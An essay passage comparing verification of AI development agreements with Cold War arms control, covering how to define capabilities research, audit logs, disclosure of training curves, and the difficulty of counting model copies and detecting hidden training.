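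In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest counting doubtful work as capability research to leave less room for mislabelling. They think restricting something harmless is much better than missing something that speeds up progress. SALT II's negotiators had less freedom to adopt such a broad definition, because each government was protecting particular missiles.

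Some customers pay to have the AI company keep no record of their conversations, so the logs that Dean and Larsen propose would leave those transcripts out. An auditor would know how much compute these customers used but not what they used it for. Like encrypting telemetry, this practice has a legitimate purpose but could also hide a violation.

Disclosure also helps competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would show rivals where the company stood, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve twelve days later, whereas the American and Soviet governments did not exchange throw-weights until 1991. But the companies released only what they chose to, and neither gave the other its test text or methods.

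Counting AI models is much harder than counting missiles. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and each silo held one missile. A model is a set of computer files, which a company can copy in hours and a thief can steal. A state could delete every declared copy and keep another on secret hardware.

Hidden training may also be getting easier. If a developer can build a leading model with less than 10^26 operations, and that amount falls every year, a smaller cluster of chips is enough to break an agreement. backslashN called Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. Nesov was less pessimistic, because the most dangerous abilities may still need more compute than that. Both could be right at different times, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every level of ability.

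The other main difference is how soon a violator could benefit. American intelligence detected the SS-25 long before the Soviet Union deployed it, but a company that broke a rule on internal use of a model could benefit the same day. Even fortnightly reports might reach an auditor only after the model had helped train a better one.
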